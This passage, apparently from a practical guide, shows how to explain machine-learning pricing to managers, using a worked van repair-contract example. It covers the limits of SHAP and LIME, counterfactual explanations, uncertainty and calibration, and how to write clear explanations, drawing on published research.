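A manager cannot tell from the $27.50 that mileage added to the forecast whether another 10,000 miles would raise it further. Two models could both attribute $27.50 to mileage but differ beyond 130,000 miles. The forecast could keep rising in one model and fall in the other because most vans with more miles than that have already had the repair.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can happen with any attribution method that, like SHAP, is linear and complete, meaning that its amounts add up to the difference from the baseline. For any two ways a forecast might respond to small changes in mileage, they showed how to construct two models that respond in those ways but for which the method gives mileage the same amount. Somebody who sees only the attribution cannot tell the models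 apart, and without further assumptions there is no guarantee that they will do better than guessing.

The theorem requires a type of model that can represent lines with bends, as neural networks easily can. It also requires a baseline that includes cases some distance from the one in question, as a sample of past vans nearly always does. It does not apply to purely linear models, where the attribution does show how the forecast responds.

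Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data, in case these behaved better than models built to prove a theorem. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and checked whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment, while LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The tests did not include tree-based models, which are common in pricing, so they don't show how often SHAP would mislead a pricing manager in this way.

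As a remedy, they suggest changing the input and running the model again. A general guarantee about whether a model reacts to any of ten inputs takes roughly 20,000 runs. But a manager usually has a question about a single van, which one run can answer.

Analysts use such runs to build a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the price to be different. To explain a price, the analyst has to run the optimizer and the pricing rules as well as the forecast model. The results for the van below use the earlier purchase chances and the 10% limit on increases.

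| Change to the van | Forecast | Optimizer's proposal | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $240 | $330 | $319 |
| Average age | $200 | $330 | $319 |
| Average mileage | $205 | $330 | $319 |
| Average age and mileage | $180 | $310 | $310 |

Age and mileage each account for about half of the $60. Changing just one of them to the average would leave the price at $319, because the forecast would still be above $190, the point below which the optimizer switches to $310. The price would be lower only if both were average. The price also depended on what the customer paid last year. If that had been $300 instead of $290, the limit would have allowed the full $330.

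Software can search for the smallest change that alters the price, but an unrestricted search may return an impossible or implausible van. The analyst should rule out values that cannot occur and make related inputs change together, since a van that is three years younger will usually have fewer miles too. An eight-year-old van with 10,000 miles is possible but rare, so the model's forecast for it is based on very little data. The analyst can guard against such results simply by searching past quotes for the most similar real van that got a lower price.

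A realistic alternative may still be one the customer can't achieve, because they can't reduce a van's age or mileage. "A five-year-old van with 75,000 miles would cost $310" helps a customer decide which of several vans to cover, but only explains the price to a customer who has one van.

The analyst should also avoid counterfactuals that only just change the price. A van with a forecast of $188 gets the $310 price today, but the next retraining may move the forecast to $192 and the price back to $319. A price usually has several valid counterfactuals, and showing two or three makes it harder to pick only the one that suits the firm.

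### Inputs that rise and fall together

Older vans usually have more miles, so a model can forecast repairs about equally well by relying mostly on age or mostly on mileage. Which one it relies on more may depend on random choices made during training. An explanation of one version's forecast might attribute $32.50 to age and $27.50 to mileage, while an explanation of the next version's might attribute $20 to age and $40 to mileage, even though both versions forecast $240.

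Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. For example, if two equally good models rely on age and mileage in opposite orders, an accurate ranking has to change from one to the other.

To see how often this happens, they trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, varying only the random seed. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated inputs swapped places in more than 10% of the models. In a simulation of a lender, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for the rejection depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

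Correlated inputs swap only when they are also about equally important. In a set of real loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history were strongly correlated, but age mattered about three times as much and the two never swapped.

Caraker and colleagues say SHAP computes correct values for each model. The mistake is to treat one model's ranking of inputs as a lasting fact about vans. A manager can notice the problem when a routine update changes the main reason given for prices but hardly changes the prices. An analyst can look for it earlier by listing pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 and retraining the model five times with different seeds.

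If the two inputs swap, the firm can honestly report only that age and mileage together add $60. Caraker and colleagues also suggest averaging the attributions of at least 25 models. This almost eliminated the swapping on artificial data, but in one breast cancer dataset the most troublesome pair still swapped about 30% of the time. Averaging also takes a lot of computing for a firm that wants to explain a single quote, and the combined figure is easier to defend.

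### Two explanations of the same forecast

Two methods may explain the same model's forecast differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy had pushed the model toward refusal according to one explanation and away from it according to another.

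The researchers compared six methods on four datasets. In one test, a neural network predicted criminals' risk scores from only seven inputs. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked several people's inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about a simple statistical model.

They also showed conflicting explanations to data scientists and academic researchers and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose Kernel SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that included it. Its popularity is a poor reason to choose it, because a well-known method can still give an explanation that doesn't fit the model.

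Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things, not because either is wrong. SHAP may give mileage a large amount because this van has far more miles than average, while LIME gives it a small one because a few more miles would make little difference. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which method is correct often has no answer until someone specifies what the explanation should measure. The firm should therefore choose a method for each kind of question in advance. SHAP with an average baseline is a reasonable way to explain why a van costs more than most, but rerunning the model is better than either method for showing what would happen if the van had fewer miles.

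*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This could spare managers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Explanations can also disagree because of random noise, since Kernel SHAP and LIME both work from samples. An analyst can measure this noise by running the same explanation twice. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, did this for 120 people whose income a fixed model had classified as high or low. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as Kernel SHAP's. Patel also replaced exact ages with three, five or ten age groups. In four of the six versions of this test, the change in LIME's result for age was no larger than the change from running LIME again.

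The amount SHAP gave to age did change by more than its noise. Depending on the grouping, 45% to 94% of the people got a substantially different amount while the model still put them in the same income class. The order of the inputs hardly changed. When the model is fixed, as here, a manager can trust the order more than the exact dollar amounts, and $32.50 could be rounded to "about $30". Retraining the model is a bigger risk to the order than rerunning SHAP. On a neural network, Caraker and colleagues found that rerunning Kernel SHAP made 11% of input pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 87% unstable.

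More computing reduces the noise, but some critics object to the SHAP values themselves. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a two-input model whose SHAP values mislead even when calculated exactly. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) accept that SHAP values as now defined have serious flaws. They want to keep Shapley's way of dividing credit but redefine the scores, and their first experiments support this. Until common software adopts such a change, the simplest way to check an explanation that looks wrong is to change an input and rerun the model.

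### Explanations arranged to look harmless

A firm may also have reasons to want a particular explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let customers and regulators test it. LIME and SHAP both examine a model by feeding it artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers built models that judged real people only by race or gender but judged artificial cases by harmless inputs. Standard LIME and SHAP software then produced explanations that pointed to the harmless inputs.

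This attack works only if the model's owner intends to deceive and the inspector cannot look inside the model. A manager has little reason to suspect the firm's own analysts of this. The risk is greater when an outside company supplies both the prices and the explanations.

An easier way to change an explanation is to group the input values differently, without altering the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained a model's predictions of people's incomes from US census data, first using exact ages and then using age groups. For one person, age dropped from the most important input to the fifth. The researchers also showed that someone can deliberately choose the groups to make age look unimportant while hardly changing the predictions.

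Grouping ages is routine, so an analyst could cause the same distortion by accident. In a later test with a different type of model and different census data, Patel found much smaller effects on the order of inputs. The size of the distortion evidently depends on the case, so a firm cannot assume its own is small.

It is a warning sign when an explanation gives little weight to an input but prices vary with it. If a vendor's explanations give the customer's postcode almost no weight, an analyst can pull real quotes for vans of the same age and mileage and compare them across postcodes. Because this check uses real quotes, it will expose a model that behaves well only on artificial cases. The comparison needs care, because customers in different postcodes may also differ in other ways that affect the price. The firm can also ask the vendor which baseline the explanations use, how they group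 inputs and how they fill in missing ones. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

### The model and the market

The most serious misreading is to treat an attribution as evidence of how customers behave, when it describes how a model uses its inputs. Managers can make this mistake even when the explanation is faithful and nobody has tampered with it.

Suppose a hotel charges $200 a night in August and sells 90 rooms, and charges $100 in November and sells 40. A demand model given the price but not the month will predict five more rooms sold for every extra $10. For an August night, SHAP would attribute 25 rooms above the average of 65 to the $200 price. This accurately describes the model, but the hotel sold more rooms in August because people take vacations then, and it raised its price because it expected them.

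The optimizer would act on the same mistake. In November it would propose $200, based on a forecast of 90 rooms sold for $18,000. If each extra $10 actually drives away three November guests, the hotel will sell 10 rooms and take in $2,000, half of what it earns at $100.

Adding the month as an input may not solve the problem. If the price is always $200 in August and always $100 in November, the effect of price cannot be separated from the effect of the month. The hotel needs data from nights in the same month at different prices. Zalando's model is restricted so that a deeper discount never lowers predicted demand. A similar restriction would prevent the hotel's model from getting the direction of the price effect wrong, but the model could still get the size badly wrong.

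A study of online car parts in Brazil, *Suggesting Product Prices in Automotive E-Commerce*, shows how natural the misreading is. Regino, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict prices from a sample of 100,000 products and used SHAP to explain the best one. Products that had sold more units tended to get higher predicted prices, which the researchers suggest reflects popularity and demand. They may be right, but the model learned what sellers charge, not what buyers would pay. The pattern could also arise because well-known brands both cost more and sell more. A seller who raised a price because the part had sold well would be assuming a cause that the study did not test.

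The same data also have the correlation problem. Two of the model's inputs, initial stock and current stock, rise and fall together closely (with a correlation of 0.91), so it would be unwise to read much into the separate importance of either one.

Medicine has a well-known case of a model learning the effects of past decisions. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than others because, in the training data, hospitals had often sent them straight to intensive care, and most of them survived. An attribution would have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk. That would describe the model correctly and help someone looking for faults, but a doctor who took it as medical advice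 could send home a patient who then dies.

Repair records can mislead in the same way. If the firm has been giving its oldest vans free inspections, they may break down less often than slightly newer ones, and great age will then lower the model's forecast of breakdowns. But the inspections kept those vans reliable, so they would break down more often if the firm stopped the inspections to save money.

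Attributions can support claims about causes only with further assumptions about how the data came about. Sarpong and Commey say researchers rarely state these assumptions and real data satisfy them even more rarely. The marginal version of SHAP has a causal interpretation, but only for an input's effect on the model's output. For example, winding back the van's odometer would lower the forecast without making a breakdown less likely.

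An effect that contradicts what people in the trade know is a warning sign, such as higher prices appearing to attract guests or asthma appearing to protect patients. The manager is often better placed than the analyst to notice this. The next step is to ask who set that input in the past and why. If staff set it in response to the outcome they expected, as the hotel did with its prices, the model probably treats their response to that outcome as a cause of it.

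An analyst can then check whether the effect still appears within a single month, if prices varied during that month. The most reliable check is an experiment, such as charging $110 on a randomly chosen half of the hotel's November nights and $100 on the rest. If the hotel sells fewer rooms at $110, the model is wrong about price, even if SHAP describes the model accurately.

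## Showing how uncertain the forecast is

A manager can follow how the van's price was calculated from the forecast, and see which inputs moved it, without learning how far to trust the 12% chance of repair it starts from. That forecast is uncertain in two ways. Even if exactly 12 of every 100 such vans need the repair, nobody knows whether this one will. Statisticians call this chance in the outcome aleatoric uncertainty. The firm also estimated the 12% from a limited number of vans, so the true rate may be 9% or 15%. This doubt about the forecast itself is called epistemic uncertainty.

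*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) describes an estate agent who knows rural homes and has to value a luxury home in the city. Her price range is wide partly because house prices vary and partly because she has little experience of such homes. More examples would reduce the uncertainty caused by her inexperience, but not the variation in prices. Extra information, such as the state of the roof, could reduce that variation, but she would then need more examples to learn how it affects the price.

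### What each kind does to the margin

Suppose the 12% comes from 450 similar vans, 54 of which needed the repair. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 9% to 15% for the true rate. The table shows what the $319 price would earn at each rate, and what the firm would charge if it knew the rate.

| True repair rate | Expected repairs | Margin at $319 | Optimizer's proposal | Price after the 10% rule |
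|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $180 | $99 | $310 | $310 |
| 12% | $240 | $39 | $330 | $319 |
| 15% | $300 | −$21 | $350 | $319 |

The contract breaks even at a rate just under 14%, which is inside the range. Uncertainty about the rate doesn't by itself require a higher price, because if 9% and 15% are equally likely, the average is still 12% and the expected cost is still $240. The danger is that a wrong rate affects every similar contract at once, while good and bad luck on individual contracts largely cancel out.

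| Similar contracts sold at $319 | Chance of an overall loss if the rate is exactly 12% | Chance of an overall loss if the rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 15% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 11% |

Chance accounts for nearly all the risk when a manager sells one contract, but a manager responsible for 10,000 contracts faces risk almost entirely from uncertainty about the rate. Selling more contracts won't remove that uncertainty.

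The boundary between chance and doubt depends on the model. If the firm started recording oil changes, it might find that well-kept vans break down 5% of the time and neglected ones 30%, so some of what looked like chance was missing information. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) therefore treats the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the model. *Position* (2025), which concerns language-model agents, goes further, arguing that no method can separate the two exactly. A firm can usefully tell a manager that it has few records of such vans, but it shouldn't report an exact percentage of the uncertainty as doubt.

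### Unusual vans and new products

The forecast is less certain when there are fewer similar cases. If the 12% came from 50 vans, six of which needed the repair, the range would be roughly 6% to 24%. At 24%, the firm would lose an average of $201 per contract, but the price report would look the same.

In *From Explaining to Enabling*, Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) found this problem in advice to insurance customers. For one flood policy, moving the insured contents upstairs lowered the predicted loss ratio, a measure of how costly a claim would be, from 0.46 to 0.31. But the model's 80% upper limit after the move was 0.56, higher than the original forecast, so the improvement might not be real. They also tested suggested changes for drivers in an artificial dataset, accepting a suggestion only if its upper limit met the target. Between 0.2% and 3.8% of the suggestions passed, depending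 on the method that produced them. An analyst can apply the same test to the alternative vans in a counterfactual explanation.

The simplest warning is a count of similar past cases, with a flag when the count falls below a set minimum. The system can also train several models on different samples of the data and flag cases where their forecasts differ widely. Five models might give forecasts of 11% to 13% for an ordinary van but 6% to 24% for an unusual one. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the data used to train all five models may have the same gap. *Position* also cites a study in which measures meant to capture chance detected unfamiliar cases about as well as measures meant to capture doubt. A flag is therefore a reason for the manager to check a case, but it doesn't identify the problem.

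All of these checks can fail when a product is new. A firm that starts covering electric vans may have thousands of diesel records and a narrow forecast range, but electric vans have different parts and fail in different ways. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls this ontological uncertainty, or doubt about whether the model's variables and categories fit the case at all. No calculation from diesel records can measure it. The forecast should therefore include a sentence telling the manager that it is based on diesel vans.

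### Reading a calibration table

Before the firm sells a contract, an analyst can check calibration, the match between forecasts and observed rates, on past vans that were left out of the model's training data. In this invented example, the fourth column shows the range that should contain the number of repairs about 95% of the time if the forecasts are right.

| Forecast | Vans | Repairs forecast | Range from chance | Actual repairs | Actual rate |
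|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,000 | 60 | 45–75 | 63 | 6.3% |
| 12% | 1,000 | 120 | 100–140 | 117 | 11.7% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 29–51 | 54 | 27% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 6–18 | 16 | 40% |

The last row has the biggest gap, ten percentage points, but with only 40 vans that could easily be luck. The 20% row is more worrying. Its 54 repairs are outside the range, and if the true rate is 27%, the firm underestimates the cost of each such contract by $140. The manager should still expect about one row in 20 to fall outside its range by luck. The manager would need further tests to judge losses on contracts already sold.

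A well-calibrated forecast may still not be useful. A model that gave every van the fleet's average breakdown rate would be calibrated, but the firm would overcharge for new vans and undercharge for old ones. The 12% row could also combine highway vans that break down 6% of the time with city vans that break down 18% of the time. An analyst should make separate tables for groups that the firm prices or sells to differently.

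### Prediction intervals and the conformal guarantee

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. It is nearly useless for one van because the repair costs nothing 88% of the time. An 80% interval can therefore contain only $0, while a 90% interval has to include $2,000. Intervals work better for totals and for demand, such as next week's sales of a shoe.

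The 9% to 15% range above is a confidence interval. It describes the underlying rate, not what will happen to particular vans. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) reports research in which 95% confidence intervals misled people more than 95% prediction intervals did, so every chart should be labelled with the type of interval it shows.

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's past errors. Manna, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-free inference for LightGBM and GLM with Tweedie loss*, set out the common "split" version. The analyst trains the model on part of the data, uses it to forecast the rest, and sorts the errors by size, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. The interval is then

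forecast ± q, where q is the kth smallest error and k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of errors and α (alpha) is the share of misses the firm will tolerate. With 99 past products and α at 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 45 pairs, a forecast of 140 pairs becomes an interval of 95 to 185 pairs. Sales of 90 pairs would then be unusual. The method works with any forecast model, including one that produces single numbers, as Zalando's does.

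The interval will contain the new outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 90%. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, because its large errors make the intervals wide. But the past and new cases must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same population and their order makes no difference.

That condition fails when the market changes. Intervals based on errors from a flat housing market would be too narrow in a year like 2021, when Zillow's forecasts lagged behind rising prices. The condition can also fail in a stable market, depending on which offers customers accept. If they mostly accept offers that are too cheap, the vans under contract are no longer a fair sample of the vans the firm quoted for, and an interval that is right for quotes may be wrong for contracts. Using recent errors helps with a slow change but not with a sudden one.

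The 90% is also an average over all cases. If nine in ten products are ordinary and their intervals contain the actual outcome 94% of the time, the intervals for the remaining, unusual products could do so only 54% of the time and the guarantee would still hold. Manna and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling each error by the spread expected for that kind of case, which widens the intervals where outcomes vary more. Fernandes Machado and Huang use a similar adjustment and acknowledge that it offers no guarantee for individual cases.

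Forecasts of insurance claims have wide intervals whatever the method, because most customers claim nothing and a few claim a great deal. An upper limit is often enough for costs, and *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem* (2025) gives a method for intervals that run from zero to that limit.

### What people do with uncertainty information

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 445 people each made 40 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some received no help, some saw an AI prediction, and some also saw how uncertain that prediction was. The prediction raised accuracy a lot, and the uncertainty raised it a little more (p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance). The researchers had used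 the correct answers to make sure the uncertainty estimates were good. A firm forecasting next year's repairs can't do that, because it doesn't yet know what the repairs will be.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which people were given lists of possible answers produced by a conformal method. The lists were longer when the model's prediction was less certain. People were more accurate with these lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) caution in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what a decision maker wants. The van's manager, for example, needs to know whether the repair rate is likely to exceed 14%, which a 90% interval answers only indirectly.

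Experiments on prices and costs have mostly measured how much people rely on the AI, not whether they make better decisions. Holstein and colleagues had 80 people estimate house prices, see an AI's price range, and revise their estimates. The wider the range, the less people moved their estimates toward its middle, whether the researchers attributed the width to chance or to gaps in the AI's knowledge, which made no significant difference. People also moved their estimates much less if their first guess was already inside the range. A wide range is more likely to include a manager's first guess, so the manager may leave a bad guess unchanged.

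With another 80 people, the researchers compared a plain range with one that also had two ratings, one for chance and one for doubt, each running from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance hardly changed (0.45 with the ratings and 0.48 without, where 1 means adopting the AI's figure). But people who saw the ratings rejected the advice more often when chance was high, and the result for high doubt was borderline.

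Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, did find a difference between chance and doubt. When 240 people predicted health insurance costs, both reduced reliance on the AI, but chance reduced it more. Doubt should matter more to a firm selling thousands of contracts, because chance, unlike doubt, largely averages out across them. A display that reports chance should therefore add that it is normal and that the price already allows for its average cost.

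### Frequencies, dots, ranges and words

Presenting probabilities as counts is popular, but the evidence for it is mixed. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites research in favor of counts, while *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that "10%" can be easier to understand than "10 in 100". It is easy to give both forms, as in "12 of 100 such vans (12%)".

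People often misread intervals. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), some participants confused the shaded band around a forecast with the forecast itself. A quantile dot plot replaces the band with a small number of dots that show the range of equally likely outcomes. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), each plot had 20 dots worth 5% each, so a reader could find a probability by counting dots. *MetaExplorer* reports that people interpreted such plots better than intervals in several studies. Better reading may not lead to better decisions, though. When Marusich and colleagues tested 600 more people, participants did no better with dot plots than with a needle on a dial, and no better with a full distribution than with a single probability.

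Holst and colleagues analyzed how 543 members of the public in the United States and 452 in Norway understood different descriptions of a real study of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. When no margin of error was given, a plain statement of the researchers' certainty raised the share of people who correctly understood the uncertainty from 21% to 37% in the United States and from 42% to 53% in Norway. Adding a margin of error helped people understand how precise the result was, but even then no more than 36% of any group understood this correctly. The participants were not pricing managers, but a firm should not assume that managers will understand "± 3 points" without an explanation.

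Single words such as "likely" are risky because readers attach different numbers to them. Using a language model to write the explanation can add another mismatch. USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* covers a test of 17 common phrases, such as "probable" and "little chance", and reports that the models' numbers do not always match the words people use. A firm that wants to write "likely" should give the word one numerical meaning and print that number beside it.

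AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes five surveys, including a field experiment with BBC News, on whether admitting doubt reduces trust, as some managers may fear. It concludes that people "can handle the truth" and become overconfident in a number reported without any uncertainty.

### One price or a whole product line

For a single price, a few words and numbers are enough: "About 12 of 100 vans like this (12%) will need the repair. We have records of 450 such vans, and the true figure is probably between 9 and 15. At $319 we lose money on average if the true figure is 14 or more." This tells the manager how likely the repair is, how uncertain that estimate is, and how high the repair rate must be for the price to lose money. A chart would add little, because a van either needs the repair or doesn't.

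For a product line, the total margin can take many values, so a dot plot is more useful. If the firm sells 1,000 of these contracts, three of the 20 dots will fall below zero. The manager also needs the calibration table and a list of flagged products, because the total margin can look good even when a few products are badly priced.

When drawing the dots, the analyst has to account for uncertainty about the repair rate by choosing a different plausible rate for each simulated year before simulating that year's breakdowns. If every simulated year used a rate of exactly 12%, at most one dot would fall below zero, and the line would look much safer than it is.

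## Writing the explanation for the manager

The firm can now break down the van's price by stage, divide the forecast among its inputs and state how uncertain the forecast is. A full account would fill several pages, and a manager with forty quotes to approve in a morning will not read them. The writer has to leave most of it out, and the manager's question is the best guide to what to keep.

### Matching the answer to the question

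Pricing managers mostly need answers to six questions. The table shows what to include to answer each one. It is based on an assumed breakdown of last year's $290 into $200 for expected repairs, $40 for expenses and a $50 margin.

| Question | What answers it | For the van |
|---|---|---|
| Why this price? | The breakdown by stage | $240 + $40 + $50 = $330, which the 10% limit reduces to $319 |
| Why did it change? | The same breakdown for the last quote | Expected repairs up $40, margin down $11, price up $29 |
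| Why does a similar product cost less? | The inputs that differ, run through the whole system | A five-year-old van with 75,000 miles would cost $310 |
| What would change it? | A rerun with different inputs or rules | $330 without the 10% limit |
| How sure is the system? | A frequency, the number of past cases and the break-even point | 12 in 100, from 450 vans; a loss on average from 14 |
| What would an override cost? | Expected profit at both prices | About $2.70 a quote if the manager charges $310 |

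The override figure comes from comparing an expected profit of $15.00 per quote at $310 with about $17.70 at $319. The analyst doesn't need a demand forecast to answer a manager who would rather repeat last year's $290. Each sale at that price brings in $10 more than it costs, so the firm would earn at most $10 a quote, even if every customer bought. Both comparisons assume that the 12% is right. If the manager doubts it, the analyst should rerun the calculation with the manager's own figure.

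In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) match users' questions to explanation methods for AI systems in general. They describe interviews with 20 designers about what users of 16 applications ask, which produced more than 50 questions in nine groups. They pair SHAP and LIME with "why" questions, and counterfactual methods with "how to be that" questions, which are about what would have to change to get a different result. None of the nine groups covers the cost of ignoring the system, which a pricing manager should know before every override.

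A firm may choose an explanation based on the software it has rather than on what the manager asked. For example, a firm with software for drawing SHAP charts may send one to everyone, including the manager who only wanted to know what the price would be without the 10% limit.

### The price the manager expected

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. A main finding is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected. Miller calls the actual event the fact and the expected one the foil.

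People often leave the foil, the alternative they expected, unspoken, but it determines which answers are useful. In Miller's example, somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the person expected her to leave the door closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. In the same way, "because the van has 130,000 miles" is no use to a manager if the cheaper van on the next line has 128,000.

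A manager may compare the price with another possible price for the same van, with the price of a different van, or with last year's price. Miller's review includes all three kinds of contrast. The questions "Why not $290?" and "Why has it gone up from $290?" are easy to confuse.

"Why not $290?" is about today, and the answer is the $10 margin that such a price would leave.

Answering "Why has it gone up?" requires a comparison with last year. If the analyst runs last year's age and mileage through today's system, the forecast is $200, but the optimizer still proposes $330 and the customer still pays $319. It would therefore be misleading to write that mileage raised the price, even though expected repairs have risen by $40, mostly because of the extra mileage.

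Something else must have changed too. Suppose the firm used a flat $50 margin last year and has since introduced the optimizer. With the flat margin, this year's van would also come to $330, and the rule would again reduce that to $319. Either change alone would have raised the price to the limit, so an honest answer has to include both.

Contrasting two cases usually saves work, because the writer only has to explain how they differ. Miller notes that the cases must have largely similar histories. A delivery van of the same make is therefore a better comparison than a pickup truck on a farm.

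In pricing, the foil is often already on the screen, as last year's price or the price the manager just typed. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should represent the decision-maker's own reasoning. If a manager types $290, the system could ask for a brief reason and respond to it.

Miller also found that people expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and find causes more satisfying than statistics. "The van did 35,000 miles last year" is a better opening than "12% of similar vans need the repair". The manager still needs the 12% to judge the risk, but it can come later.

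An explanation also differs from a justification, which argues that a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. If the system didn't use market prices, "Our price is close to the market average" may justify the price, but it doesn't explain how the system set it.

### Two explanations of $319

Here is a poor explanation of the van's price:

> The recommended price is $319, which our AI found to be optimal based on this vehicle's profile and current market conditions. The main factors were vehicle age (+$32.50), mileage (+$27.50), and risk score (12%). Confidence in this price is high.

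And here is a better one, for a manager who expected to charge $290 again:

> The price is $319, up from $290. We expect repairs on this van to cost $240, which is $40 more than last year, mainly because of the extra 35,000 miles. With $40 of expenses, the contract costs us $280 on average, so $290 would leave us only $10. The software calculated a price of $330, and our 10% limit on increases reduced that to $319. About 12 in 100 vans like this need the repair, based on 450 past vans. We lose money on average if the true figure is 14 or more. Charging $310 would lower our expected profit by about $2.70 a quote. The forecast uses only age and mileage, so if you know the van is about to do different work, it's worth calling the pricing analyst before you send the quote.

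The dollar amounts in the poor version are correct but misleading. $32.50 and $27.50 are differences from the repair forecast for an average van, but a manager who sees them under a price will mistake them for parts of the price. "Optimal" is wrong because a rule moved the price away from the optimizer's choice. "High" confidence is undefined. Nothing in the text helps the manager decide whether to override the price.

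The better version starts with the price the manager expected, names the pricing rule, and asks for any relevant information the manager has that the system lacks. It says only that mileage raised the expected cost of repairs, without claiming that mileage raised the price.

It is well over a hundred words long, though, which is too much to read forty times in a morning. Liao and Varshney cite research showing that people take in explanations less well when they are short of time. One remedy they describe is progressive disclosure, which shows a simple version first and the details on request. The line beside the price could be "Up $29, the most our 10% limit allows; the software proposed $330", and the manager could click to see the rest.

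The longer text also reveals the firm's costs and the price it wanted to charge, so the manager should not paste it into an email to the customer.

### Goodwill payments at BMW

Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, designed explanations for a similar decision at the carmaker BMW and asked staff for their opinions. The decision was how much goodwill to pay, meaning money a carmaker chooses to put toward a repair outside the warranty in the hope of keeping the customer. The dealer requests goodwill, and BMW pays from 0% to 100% of the repair cost, in steps of ten percentage points. In an earlier set of 688,879 requests, fixed rules settled about half and assessors decided the rest. BMW had a model that recommended what share to pay, but it was too complex for anyone to see the reasons for its recommendations.

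The model learned to copy the assessors' past decisions. Nobody can check whether those decisions were right, because BMW never learns how a customer would have reacted to a different payment. An explanation can therefore show why the model recommends 50%, but not whether 50% is good for BMW.

The researchers first surveyed 36 people who used, built or supervised the system. Each group either was most positive about explanations that rank the inputs behind a single decision or at least agreed with them. A second survey, with 23 people, compared two charts and two texts, all based on SHAP values. Participants chose one of the texts about half the time, and the system's users chose it nearly two-thirds of the time. That text lists the strongest reasons for and against paying and compares the recommendation with the dealer's request.

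Here is an invented example of such a text: "The dealer asked for 80%. We recommend 50%. For: regular servicing, only four years old. Against: high mileage, expensive parts." The less popular text also grouped the reasons by direction but left out the dealer's request. The preference for including the request fits Miller's account, since the request is a ready-made foil, but such a small survey can't show why people had that preference.

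The team also tested how stable the reasons were by making changes to a car's mileage, age and repair costs that were so small they should hardly matter. In 100 test cases, the list of the two most important inputs changed at most 4% of the time. The top three changed 12% or 18% of the time, depending on whether the model was assessing labor or parts, and the top five changed in about half the cases. A text like this should therefore give two or three reasons, not five.

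Haas and colleagues recommend that the assessor and the model decide separately, and that the assessor consult the explanation when their decisions differ. A pricing manager could do the same with the few largest quotes.

The staff agreed that the explanations increased their trust and that they would follow a recommendation because of its explanation. The surveys did not measure whether the explanations improved the staff's decisions. There is a risk that they did not, because the audit in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that explanations made analysts more confident without improving their performance.

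### What hotel software now offers

Some vendors now build explanations into their products. RoomPriceGenie, a Swiss company whose software recommends room rates, launched a feature called Price Explanations on June 18, 2026. According to Hospitality.today's *RoomPriceGenie now tells hoteliers why the rate changed* (2026), the feature explains each recommended rate in plain language beside it, so the hotelier does not have to open a separate report. It also warns when the hotel's own fixed prices or caps would stop the software from fully responding to demand.

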